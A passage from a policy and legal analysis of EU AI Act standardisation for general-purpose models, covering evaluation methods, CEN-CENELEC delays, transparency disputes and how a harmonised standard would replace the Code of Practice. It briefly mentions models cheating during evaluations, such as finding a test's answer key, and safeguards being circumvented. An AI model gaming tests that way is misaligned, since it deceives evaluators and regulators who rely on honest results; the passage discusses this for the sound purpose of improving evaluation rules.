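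Bisconti and Galisai's main technical proposal is to judge reproducibility by whether the measured property stays stable when conditions vary in controlled ways. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a second laboratory cannot expect identical outputs. An evaluator would first fix the software versions and random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices) and take a baseline measurement. The evaluator would then vary the conditions, for instance by rewording the prompts, and report how much the result changes. Providers could also supply the test environment as a software package so that third parties can easily rerun the test.

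For Corvus, this would mean repeating the hospital attack with differently worded instructions and on other hardware. A success rate that stayed between 8% and 12% would be much stronger evidence than one that varied between 2% and 40%, even if both averaged 10%. The rule would apply equally well to next year's model and simulated network.

Someone still has to supply the tests. Tamponi and colleagues suggest a stable general standard, more detailed standards for each domain, and a repository of tests and benchmarks that European standards bodies would maintain and providers could add to. They designed this for high-risk systems, but it suits models at least as well, because tests for models go out of date even faster.

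The presumption of conformity would probably not extend automatically to tests that the standards bodies added to the repository after the Commission had assessed the standard. Tamponi and colleagues treat providers' own contributions as informative only, which avoids this problem but means that using those tests would bring no presumption. A workable compromise might be to keep the rules for selecting tests in the standard and use the repository as a source of candidates.

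### Would such a standard only certify paperwork?

Tamponi and colleagues studied robustness, a system's ability to keep performing well when conditions change. They warn that general standards could become "operationally meaningless" and lead to superficial compliance.

Two studies used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in medical images but tested its robustness differently. In the first, on kidney cancer, researchers attacked the model with six kinds of deliberately manipulated images. In the second, on tuberculosis, researchers trained the model on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones. Both approaches would satisfy a clause that required only "appropriate robustness testing", so a provider could pick whichever test its model was more likely to pass.

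For this reason they criticise the JRC for wanting standards that are general enough for many systems and precise enough to guide each provider, which they call "a hardly feasible ambition". They prefer the Commission's request for high-risk standards, which they read as calling for at least a range of technical options with guidance on when to use them. For cyber evaluations, such a range might include a simulated network, a set of known software vulnerabilities and free exploration by experts, with conditions for when a provider must use each.

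The paperwork objection is strongest against a management process. In the Corvus example, one company set its threshold at 20% and the other at 40%. Both would comply with a standard that required only a documented threshold, a safety margin and an executive's signature. Under the Code, the less cautious company still has to persuade the AI Office that its choice was justified, whereas under a standard that covered the point, the Commission would have to show that the company had not complied. A vague standard could therefore protect the public less than an equally vague code.

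Rules on method can still be specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) warns evaluators against tuning prompts and settings on the same questions they use for the final result, which it considers one of the most common and consequential mistakes in bringing out a model's capabilities. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the reported result. It treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, so a standard should probably not fix them, but it could easily require separate sets. A provider that mixed the sets would clearly have broken the rule.

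The best way to judge a proposed clause is to ask whether a competent outsider could find a provider in breach of it. An outsider could do this with rules on separate test data, complete logs, confidence intervals and the treatment of cheating, but not with rules requiring "appropriate" methods or a "healthy" safety culture, unless the standard defined those terms further. A method standard made up mainly of clauses that outsiders can check would be worth having.

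It would still have an important weakness, because a provider could carefully measure the wrong thing. Corvus might do poorly at attacking a simulated hospital but well at attacking a power grid, which nobody tested. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define what they want to measure and to justify why the test measures it. This helps, but a provider can still argue convincingly for an easy test. Letting independent evaluators choose some of the tasks would be a stronger safeguard.

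### Recent proposals

Most official work published in 2026 concerns methods. In January NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software grades the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A further publication presents a statistical technique that often measures the uncertainty of a score more precisely, and NIST illustrates the technique with data from 22 advanced models on three benchmarks. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, reports that in August NIST published a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations.

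The July NAAIMES document builds on NIST's January draft. The EU belongs to the network, so European officials already have a common text with the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and others. The document shows that some parts of an evaluation are easier to standardise than others. It recommends always using the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models, but lets evaluators adapt their prompts to each model when they want to find out what it can do. Requiring identical prompts would make results easier to compare, but evaluators might miss dangerous capabilities.

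These documents mostly cover the easier part of the problem. NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of models that act autonomously with tools, tests of propensities, and studies of how much a model helps people. Assessing the Code's four specified risks depends heavily on these kinds of tests. NAAIMES notes that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score. Standards writers face a similar temptation to choose multiple-choice tests, which are the easiest to agree on but reveal the least about whether Corvus could attack a hospital.

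Other proposals concern the organisations that carry out or standardise evaluations. Tech Policy Press describes AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. METR's experience with OpenAI shows why such rules are useful. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR had an informal understanding that the review concerned only confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. A standard could require contracts that remove this right. This would be a management rule that an outsider could check by reading the contract.

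According to the same article, RAND researchers have proposed an EU task force for evaluation standards. It would work towards internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability (roughly, whether others can reuse an evaluation). The Code already requires the first three.

The AI Office and the JRC also contributed to a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-step check on whether requiring a particular evaluation is proportionate to the burdens it imposes, such as computing power and delays, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by the AI security company Irregular. The evaluation must, for example, provide meaningful information about the risk. The check could become a clause in a method standard, because it would give providers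 and the AI Office a common way to argue about whether to require another test, though it would not determine how much risk is acceptable.

### Which duties each kind of standard could cover

The four duties in Article 55(1) suit the three kinds of standard to different degrees. The table assumes that the drafters do their work well and the Commission references the resulting standards.

| Duty | Test with a pass mark | Method for tests | Management process |
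|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Model evaluation | Only the risks it tests, and only while it is current | Most of the duty, if it includes adversarial testing | Schedules, staff, independence and records |
| (b) Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Could decide whether a tested risk is acceptable | Evidence for the assessment | The steps of the assessment and who is responsible, but not whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
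| (c) Serious incidents | Nothing | Perhaps how to analyse logs after an incident | Nearly all of it |
| (d) Cybersecurity | A small part, such as resistance to a specified attack | How to test the defences | Much of it, though not what level is adequate for a given model |

A method standard matches the evaluation duty best, because Article 55(1)(a) refers to "standardised protocols and tools". The requirement that these be "reflecting the state of the art" is also easier to meet if the standard leaves out individual tests.

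Incident reporting and cybersecurity are the easiest duties to turn into a standard. Drafters could specify who within the company receives incident reports, what staff must record and when they must inform the AI Office. For cybersecurity, they could build on the ISO/IEC 27000 family of information-security standards, which the JRC considers partly applicable to AI systems. The JRC adds that threats specific to AI, such as manipulated training data, need their own coverage. Protecting a model's weights against theft would probably need additional rules too.

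A standard would help least with the duty to assess and mitigate risk. A process standard could make sure that the provider of Corvus considers attacks on hospitals, assigns someone to deal with them and reviews the decision after each update. A method standard could make the 10% success rate more trustworthy. Only a pass mark would determine whether 10% is low enough for release, and the drafters are least able to write that part. The most realistic standard would therefore combine a testing method with some management rules and leave the release decision to the provider and the Commission.

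## Whether CEN and CENELEC can deliver such a standard

CEN and CENELEC have so far delivered one harmonised standard for the AI Act, on quality management for high-risk systems. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal about 41 months after the Commission's first request. The Commission has not yet asked them for a standard on general-purpose models. Whether they could deliver one in time to be useful depends mostly on when the Commission asks and whether people who have tested such models help write it.

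### How JTC 21 works

The members of JTC 21 are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Each sends a delegation to the committee's plenary meetings and appoints experts to the working groups that write the drafts. According to the European Commission, experts must apply to take part through their national body. A tester at a French laboratory would apply to AFNOR, but an American organisation such as METR would first have to find a European body willing to appoint its staff.

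The working groups divide the subjects between them. Working Group 2, for example, deals with risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, while Working Group 1 advises on strategy and hosts discussions on keeping the drafts consistent. The European Commission described this structure in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

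Suppose an expert proposes a clause that requires evaluators to report the number of test attempts and a 95% confidence interval. The working group rewrites it until nobody maintains a serious objection, which is roughly what consensus means in standardisation. Once the whole draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where anyone can comment through a national body and the national bodies vote on the draft. The working group then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version, which they can accept or reject but no longer rewrite. If they accept it, the standard is ratified and published.

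A dispute can therefore stop a clause at several points. The clause on confidence intervals would probably survive, because it requires little work from a provider and most experts would recognise it as good practice. A clause on how to count cheating attempts would be harder to agree on, since it could change a company's results substantially. The working group could spend months on it and still fail to get it through the enquiry.

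The Commission follows this work closely. In early 2026 seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance. In February 2025 about a dozen officials, some from the Joint Research Centre, reviewed all the drafts for high-risk systems. They found problems with the level of detail, the relationship between the standards, and their structure and scope. For other laws the Commission often pays outside consultants to check standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. This should help with a standard for models, because AI Office staff would know from supervision which parts of an evaluation cause problems.

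The officials use a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission agreed for the consultants. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company. The last criterion would be awkward for model evaluation, because the Code's rules on qualified evaluators and adequate testing time, which are among its most useful, concern a company's competence and resources. But the Commission has since referenced a standard on how companies manage quality, so it evidently does not apply this criterion rigidly.

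### The existing requests cover only high-risk systems

The Commission sent its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023. The request followed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which did not yet cover general-purpose models.

The Act already contained the duties for models when the Commission issued its second request, M/613. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) nevertheless kept the scope of the first request. It lists ten subjects, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and links them to the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. Providers of general-purpose models might find the finished standards on robustness or cybersecurity useful, but following them would not give a presumption of conformity with Article 55. CEN and CENELEC call M/613 an amendment, although legally it repealed and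 replaced the first request.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported for the news service MLex that in November 2025 the Commission was delaying standards for AI models until it had tested the Code and received feedback on its implementation. Bertuzzi warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and that new technology or changes to the law could make the standards less relevant by then.

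The Commission had still not made a standardisation request for models by 21 October 2026, according to the European Parliament. An early sign would be an entry in the Commission's annual work programme for standardisation. The February 2024 programme announced the revision of M/593, and the revised request followed 16 months later. At that pace, the Commission could issue a request for models in early 2027 only if it had begun preparing it in 2025.

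There is a good argument for waiting to request model standards. The Commission made its first request before the law was final and later had to replace it to match the adopted text. A request for model standards in 2025 would also have come too early, because nobody had yet applied the Code to a real release under supervision. The AI Office received its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so there is still little evidence about which measures work.

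The argument is weaker for rules that hardly depend on such evidence. Experts can agree that a provider should keep complete test logs without two years of experience with the Code. The Commission could request a short standard on running and reporting tests now and leave the rest for later. Bertuzzi describes companies as being in "legal limbo", which seems too strong for signatories, who can rely on the Code in the meantime.

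### The record on high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC originally had until 30 April 2025 to deliver the standards for high-risk systems. In September 2024 they told the Commission that the work was significantly delayed. The second request moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted that request, and they also missed the new deadline.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small drafting group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. CEN and CENELEC would also publish a draft without a formal vote if it won enough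 support in the public enquiry.

The second change saves time, but when the formal vote is skipped, the committee does not address comments from the enquiry until the next version of the standard. A company could then follow a standard with faults that experts had already pointed out, and would have a presumption of conformity if the Commission referenced it. This may be tolerable in a standard for quality management systems, but in one for testing dangerous capabilities, an uncorrected fault in a scoring rule could affect every provider's results for years.

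A month later the committee met in Copenhagen, where the Commission stressed the urgency of the "long-overdue" standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, several drafts were progressing but differed in maturity. The draft on quality management, later EN 18286, was the first to reach public enquiry. The enquiry closed in January 2026 without the required level of approval, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which takes part in JTC 21. The faster route required a positive enquiry, so the first draft that could have used it did not qualify.

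CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineers' portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 19 October. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, on quality management systems for high-risk AI.

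EN 18286 was the first standard with a reference, so the other nine subjects in the request had none on 19 October. ETUC reported in February that work had "accelerated significantly" since December. By then the Commission had reviewed the final version of a technical report explaining how the standards fit together, before its public enquiry. But the six most delayed drafts still had to pass through the working groups and their own enquiries, and the first enquiry had just failed. The six are unlikely to all meet the target of late 2026.

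The request expires on 28 February 2027. If important drafts are unfinished by then, the Commission will probably have to extend it or issue a third one, as it did in 2025 when the work was late.

### Why the delay moved one set of duties and not the other

Most high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it listed the lack of harmonised standards among the problems, along with delays in appointing national authorities and conformity assessment bodies.

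The legislators chose fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, and did not make the duties depend on the publication of standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore advises companies not to plan on a further extension. EN 18286 arrived about 13 months before the first of these dates. A standard that arrived a year later would leave companies almost no time to adopt it.

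The dates for the model duties did not change, probably because of the Code, which also reduced the pressure for a model standard. The lack of a model standard has so far caused no crisis comparable to the one over late standards for high-risk systems, which forced legislators to act. The signatories and the AI Office lose little if the Commission waits another year.

The providers most likely to press for a standard are those that, like Meta, reject the Code but want more protection than their own explanations give them.

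### When a model standard could arrive

The history of EN 18286 gives a rough estimate of how long such a standard would take. The public enquiry began in autumn 2025, so the lengths of the first two stages are approximate.

| Stage for EN 18286 | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | May 2023 to autumn 2025 | 29 months |
| Public enquiry | Autumn 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
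| Revision and adoption | January to July 2026 | 6 months |
| Commission's review and reference | July to October 2026 | 3 months |
| Total | | 41 months |

If the Commission requested a model standard in January 2027 and the work took equally long, the first reference would appear around June 2030. This fits Bertuzzi's warning, although he gave it a year earlier, without knowing how long EN 18286 would take.

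One finished standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and EN 18286 is a favourable example because it was the fastest of ten. It sets out a management process, a type of document that standards bodies have written for decades. Accuracy and robustness are the subjects closest to model evaluation, and neither had a referenced standard after the same 41 months. A standard on evaluation methods that progressed at the same pace as those two would arrive after June 2030.

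Drafting took about 70% of the time, so a faster start would help more than a faster vote. The next table shows how different assumptions would affect a request made in January 2027, using illustrative savings and delays.

| Assumption | Total | First reference |
|---|---|---|
| Same pace as EN 18286 | 41 months | June 2030 |
| Drafting takes half as long | About 27 months | Spring 2029 |
| Drafting takes half as long, and a successful enquiry saves another three months | About 24 months | Around January 2029 |
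| The work takes a year longer than for EN 18286 | 53 months | June 2031 |

All these dates assume that the Commission issues its request in January 2027. If it only started preparing the request then, and again took 16 months, the request would come in May 2028. At the pace of EN 18286, the first reference would follow in October 2031.

### Could the Code's text save time?

The most obvious way to shorten drafting is to start from the Code. Its Safety and Security Chapter already defines terms such as internal validity, separates the evaluation of capabilities from that of safeguards, and lists what a provider should report. Experts in JTC 21 could propose the chapter's appendix on evaluation as a first draft and spend their time on the clauses that need more precision.

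Those clauses are the difficult ones, however, because under the Commission's checklist, standards should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the Code leaves many choices to signatories. JTC 21 also needs consensus, which the Code's chairs did not need. Companies that disliked a measure in the Code could send experts to reopen the argument, as could civil-society groups that thought it too weak.

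The two texts may even differ in ambition. The Commission's 2025 request defined the state of the art as a stage of technical capability that rests on "consolidated findings" and that people in the field accept as good practice. The Code sets a higher threshold, at the forefront of research. If the Commission copied its definition into a request for models, the drafters could finish sooner, because they would need to agree only on established methods. But a provider could then satisfy the standard with an evaluation that fell short of the Code.

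This would matter for elicitation. A method for bringing out a model's hacking skills might be six months old, clearly better than its predecessors and used by only two laboratories. A signatory to the Code would have a hard time ignoring it, but it might not yet count as accepted practice under the request's definition. The Commission could avoid the problem by writing a different definition for models. It should decide whether to do so before drafting starts, since a change halfway through would take more time than the Code's text had saved.

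### International standards and other shortcuts

CEN can adopt a standard from the international organisation ISO in full under the Vienna Agreement. The Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law. In its 2025 request, it allowed this only if their definitions, objectives and requirements were compatible with the AI Act.

The Commission has already turned down ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as a way to meet the Act's quality management duty. It found that the standard differed from the Act in its understanding of risk and in the overall aim of the management system, so CEN and CENELEC had to write EN 18286. The Joint Research Centre had warned that international standards might put the organisation's goals first.

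This difference should cause less trouble for a testing method. A confidence interval means the same whether the evaluator wants to protect a company's reputation or a hospital's patients. The recommendations of NIST and the NAAIMES network on separate test data and detecting cheating would fit a European standard with little change. Neither text is an ISO standard that CEN could adopt directly, but experts could use the ideas in drafting. A formal ISO or IEC standard would still face the dispute over free public access.

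Outside evaluators may hesitate to contribute their own texts because, under CEN and CENELEC's rules, experts assign the rights to exploit their contributions to the two organisations. Experts may continue to use their own material, provided that this does not adversely affect the exploitation of the common work. A non-profit that publishes its test methods for free would want to know whether it could keep doing so before it contributed any of them.

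JTC 21's workload could lengthen the process. If a request arrived in early 2027, the committee's experts would still be finishing the standards for high-risk systems. They would then have to revise the ones that CEN and CENELEC had published without a formal vote. Assigning separate experts to models would reduce this workload, but CEN and CENELEC would first have to find them.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new standardisation law could bring binding deadlines and allow other bodies to write some standards. Deadlines alone seem unlikely to help much, because JTC 21 has already missed two. A different body might help more if it had its own evaluators, but it would have to develop a procedure for consultation and voting.

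Narrowing the task is probably the most reliable way to save time. JTC 21 could write a standard on how to plan, run and report automated capability tests, and leave studies with human participants for later. The drafters would have fewer disputes to settle and the text put to public enquiry would be shorter, but the presumption of conformity would cover less.

### Who has tested a frontier model?

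According to the Commission, a March 2025 questionnaire showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. That is an unusually broad mix for a standards committee, but the figure is hard to interpret because a consultant who works alone may count as independent and still earn most of his income from one technology company.

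Participant numbers are also a poor measure of influence. An engineer whose employer pays for the time can attend every meeting and rewrite a draft over the weekend, while a volunteer from a charity may manage one meeting a month. Only the national bodies vote on the standard.

Four European organisations receive EU money to represent groups that standards committees often neglect. Small Business Standards leads Working Group 2. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS, the environmental organisation, mostly observes. The four share about €4.2 million a year on average, but this pays for their work on all European standards, not just those for AI. Other groups, such as the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

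These organisations can judge whether a standard protects the people it should. Model evaluation also needs people who know how tests fail in practice, for example how a model finds the answer key, or why a safeguard that blocked one attack lets the next one through. Most people with that experience work for the developers, for a few outside evaluators such as METR, or for public testing bodies. People outside JTC 21 cannot tell how many of its experts have ever run a dangerous-capability test on a leading model, because even the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

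The committee may not have needed many such people so far. Someone who knows medical devices or recruitment software can write a good standard for high-risk systems without ever having tested whether a model helps someone build a weapon. A standard for model evaluation would require that kind of experience, so CEN and CENELEC would have to recruit evaluators, who are already scarce and busy.

Some funding is available for experts. StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly €8,000 each. This covers travel and some working time, but it would hardly persuade a laboratory to lend out an experienced evaluator for two years. The Commission's grants to CEN and CENELEC look more promising, because the two organisations can use them to subcontract experts where they lack technical knowledge. The AI Office's own specialists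 cannot take the place of these experts, because Commission officials may comment on drafts but not write them.

The alternative is to rely on the developers. They know the most about testing their own models, but they would have to follow the standard themselves. There are also very few of them, so a shared preference for an easy test could go unopposed unless outside evaluators took part. Recruitment software, by contrast, has many providers, whose competing interests partly cancel out.

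### The complaint about transparency

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies dominate the drafting of the AI standards. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that drafters of AI standards must make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. That position seemed difficult to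 reconcile with the Court of Justice's rulings on harmonised standards.

In its reply the Commission accepted a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, but not responsibility for the technical content. It defended industry's participation on the grounds that standards need technical knowledge and companies are their main users. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the Court's ruling in favour of public access does not apply to drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that disclosing these documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

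The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups. Experts in those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems. This is a strong objection to copying all of the rules, but not to the more modest demand that experts disclose who employs them, since disclosure would exclude nobody. The Commission replied that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need to be examined, but it is hard to see how a list of employers could reduce sales of standards.

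CEN and CENELEC pointed to their rules, under which working documents should stay within the participating bodies but anyone can comment during the public enquiry. They also pointed to the website they set up for JTC 21 and to a newsletter on inclusiveness that they support, which has about 500 subscribers. But that newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), refers readers who want details about a draft to their national standards body, because ongoing projects are confidential. The code of conduct also restricts what participants can reveal about who took part and whom they work for.

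In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to make it inclusive, but she said transparency remained an important open issue. She pointed out that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness from the standards bodies.

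The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announces that on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to act on this concern with regard to the organisations that develop the standards. She cannot force the Commission to follow her recommendations, but it usually has to explain itself if it refuses.

The inquiry concerns standards for high-risk systems, but its subject would matter even more in standards for models. Suppose JTC 21 had to choose between counting a model's cheating attempts as failures and discarding them. An expert from a company whose models cheat often might prefer one rule for good technical reasons, and the company might also benefit from it. Other experts could ask about this, but the public would see only the draft submitted for public enquiry.

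The Commission could change this through a request for a model standard. Its 2025 request already required CEN and CENELEC to report regularly on how they had involved small companies and civil society. The new request could also require them to publish a list of the drafters' employers and main clients, and to report how many of the drafters had experience of testing frontier models. CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, but they would then have to explain why the employers of people writing part of EU law should stay secret.

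## What happens to the Code once a standard is published

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published". Nobody has had to apply these words to a model provider yet, and a standard for models may not arrive before 2030. But a provider building its tests, evaluator contracts and records around the Code needs to know how long these will count as proof of compliance. The law firm Freshfields expects that standards, once issued, "will trump the codes of practice". A standard probably ranks higher, but that doesn't settle which parts of the Code lose their effect, or when.

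### Does the first standard end the Code for every duty?

On an all-or-nothing reading, the first standard published on any of the four duties ends reliance on the Code for all four. The wording of Article 55(2), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives this reading some support. Its first sentence refers to "a" standard and covers the obligations in paragraph 1 as a group. The next sentence limits the presumption of conformity with the words "to the extent that", which the legislators could also have used in the first sentence if they had wanted a gradual change. A single changeover date would also mean that the AI Office would not have to supervise one company under two texts.

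Taken literally, however, the sentence would already have stopped providers from relying on the Code. CEN and CENELEC have published EN 18286, a harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk systems, and the sentence does not require the standard to concern models. Nobody seems to draw this conclusion. The European Commission published its study on interpreting the Code's Commitment 8 on 28 October 2026, two weeks after EN 18286 took legal effect, which would have made little sense if providers could no longer rely on the Code. Every workable reading therefore adds something to the sentence, at least the words "for these obligations". A reader who accepts that a standard on high-risk systems does not affect the Code can easily accept that one on incident reporting does not affect the Code's rules on evaluation.

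That leads to a coverage reading, under which the new standard replaces the Code only to the extent that the standard covers a duty. The first two sentences of Article 55(2) are then consistent, because reliance on the Code ends where the presumption of conformity begins. Recital 117, in *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, also points to this reading, because it makes the presumption depend on the AI Office finding the published standard suitable for "the relevant obligations". The word "relevant" suggests that someone compares the standard with particular duties.

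The recital is inconclusive because it ties the start of the presumption to the AI Office's assessment but does not mention an end to reliance on codes. It calls codes a "central tool" and says, without a time limit, that providers should be able to rely on them. A recital cannot override an article, but a court would probably use this one to interpret such an unclear article.

Under Article 41, once the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, it must repeal its common specifications, or the parts of them that cover the same obligations. Supporters of the coverage reading can argue that the legislators wanted the same partial replacement for codes. Opponents can argue that the legislators included this rule in Article 41 but left it out of Article 55(2). The first argument seems better because negotiators added codes of practice late and behind closed doors, so small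 differences in wording are weak evidence of what they intended.

Both readings pose some difficulty for legal certainty, the EU principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them. The all-or-nothing reading produces one clear date for the change, but providers might not know how to prove compliance after it. If the first standard covered only incident reporting, which is among the easiest duties to standardise, providers would lose the only officially assessed guide to evaluation and get nothing in its place. The coverage reading requires them to work out where the standard stops and the Code resumes, which can be difficult, but the standard's annex should help.

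### Could a provider simply carry on with the Code?

A provider that can no longer rely on the Code might keep following it and present the same measures as alternative adequate means of compliance. Recital 117 allows such means where codes or standards are unavailable, and also where providers "choose not to rely on those". Providers would therefore not have to adopt a standard once it is published. The Commission judged the Code adequate in 2025, so it would also find it hard to explain why the same tests became inadequate when a standard was published.

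Under this reading, the word "until" would still change the provider's position, though an opponent could object that it has no effect and cite *effet utile*, the EU law principle that favours readings under which a provision achieves its purpose. Today a signatory can point to its adherence to the Code. Once a standard is published, it would have to submit its measures for assessment, and the Commission could compare them with the standard. If the standard required a confidence interval for every success rate, a provider that followed the Code and reported only percentages would have to explain why that was enough.

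A provider that followed the Code could also have the better evaluation, if the standard accepted older methods than the Code does. The presumption of conformity would still go to the provider that followed the standard.

Continued use of the Code is compatible with either reading of "until" and makes the choice between them less important in practice. However, the Commission has promised to focus its supervision of signatories on their adherence to the Code, and it could decide that this promise no longer applies. Signatories would still keep one advantage, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider code commitments when it sets a fine, and that requirement has no end date.

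The coverage reading fits the text and its purpose best, although no court has ruled on it. Legislators could have settled the question in July 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended Article 40 on standards and Article 56 on codes without changing Article 55(2).

### If a cybersecurity standard comes first

Suppose the Commission publishes the reference to a standard on protecting AI models from theft while nobody is working on a standard for evaluating them. This is plausible because standards bodies have far more experience with information security than with testing AI models. Suppose also that the standard covers access controls, encryption and staff monitoring, but not the circumvention of safety measures, which recital 115 lists among the threats providers should consider.

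The table shows how the provider of Corvus, the invented model from the hospital scenario, could then prove compliance. In this example, the provider has signed the Code and follows the new standard.

| Duty in Article 55(1) | All-or-nothing reading | Coverage reading |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Model evaluation | Alternative adequate means | The Code |
| (b) Assessing and mitigating systemic risk | Alternative adequate means | The Code |
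| (c) Serious incidents | Alternative adequate means | The Code |
| (d) Cybersecurity, where the standard covers it | Presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity |
| (d) Cybersecurity, where it does not | Alternative adequate means | The Code |

Under the all-or-nothing reading, publication of a standard on server access would require the provider to defend its 200 simulated attacks, risk tiers and safety margin as its own methods, even though the standard covers only server access. The provider could submit largely the same Model Report as before. But every other signatory with a systemic-risk model would have to do the same, and the AI Office would receive all these submissions at once without learning anything new about the models.

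This reading would also create a bad incentive. A company that disliked the Code's rules on external evaluators could support a quick, narrow standard on some other duty, knowing that publishing that standard would end everyone's reliance on those rules, whether or not the company had made a convincing case against them.

The coverage reading avoids this result, but it is harder to apply than it appears from the table, because the Code's measures depend on one another. A thief who copies Corvus can run it without the filter that blocks requests for help with break-ins, so the provider's estimate of the remaining risk depends on how well it protects the model from theft. If the standard required protection only against weaker attackers than the Code does, the provider could have a presumption of conformity for cybersecurity and still be unable to justify its risk assessment under the Code.

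The provider could solve this by exceeding the standard. It would be better for the AI Office to compare the Code with the standard before the standard takes effect and explain which of the Code's security measures still matter for the risk assessment.

### Which publication counts?

"Published" in Article 55(2) could mean when CEN and CENELEC publish the standard or when the Commission later publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

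EN 18286 shows how far apart the two steps can be. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the standard "has been published". National standards bodies also issue their own editions of European standards, and the Estonian edition has been valid since 3 August, according to Estonia's standards body (EVS, 2026).

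| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the presumption began |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 94 |
| 30 July | CEN and CENELEC announce that they have published it | 76 |
| 3 August | The Estonian edition becomes valid | 72 |
| 14 October | The standard takes legal effect through the Official Journal | 0 |

The wording slightly favours reading "published" as publication by the standards bodies. A standard is "harmonised" because the Commission requested it, whether or not the Official Journal has published its reference. Article 40(1) expressly requires that reference to be published, while Article 55(2) requires only that the standard be published. Recital 117 also places publication before the assessment of suitability. This matches practice, since CEN and CENELEC publish a text before the Commission decides on it.

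The consequences of this reading are hard to defend, however. If CEN and CENELEC published a standard on model evaluation on 1 March 2030, and the Commission took as long to publish the reference as it did for EN 18286, the reference would appear on 3 June. Suppose Corvus's successor went on sale on 15 April, after months of testing under the Code. Its provider could no longer rely on the Code for evaluation and would not yet have a presumption of conformity, even if it had followed every clause of the new standard. For the seven weeks until the reference appeared, it would have to present its work as alternative adequate means.

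The Commission might also never publish a standard's reference, since it can refuse to do so if the standard does not satisfy the law. If publication by CEN and CENELEC were enough to end reliance on the Code, even a standard that the Commission had rejected as too weak would end it. The legislators can hardly have wanted that. It would also be odd for a private document to end a right under EU law, since the Commission maintains that a standard becomes part of that law only when its reference is published.

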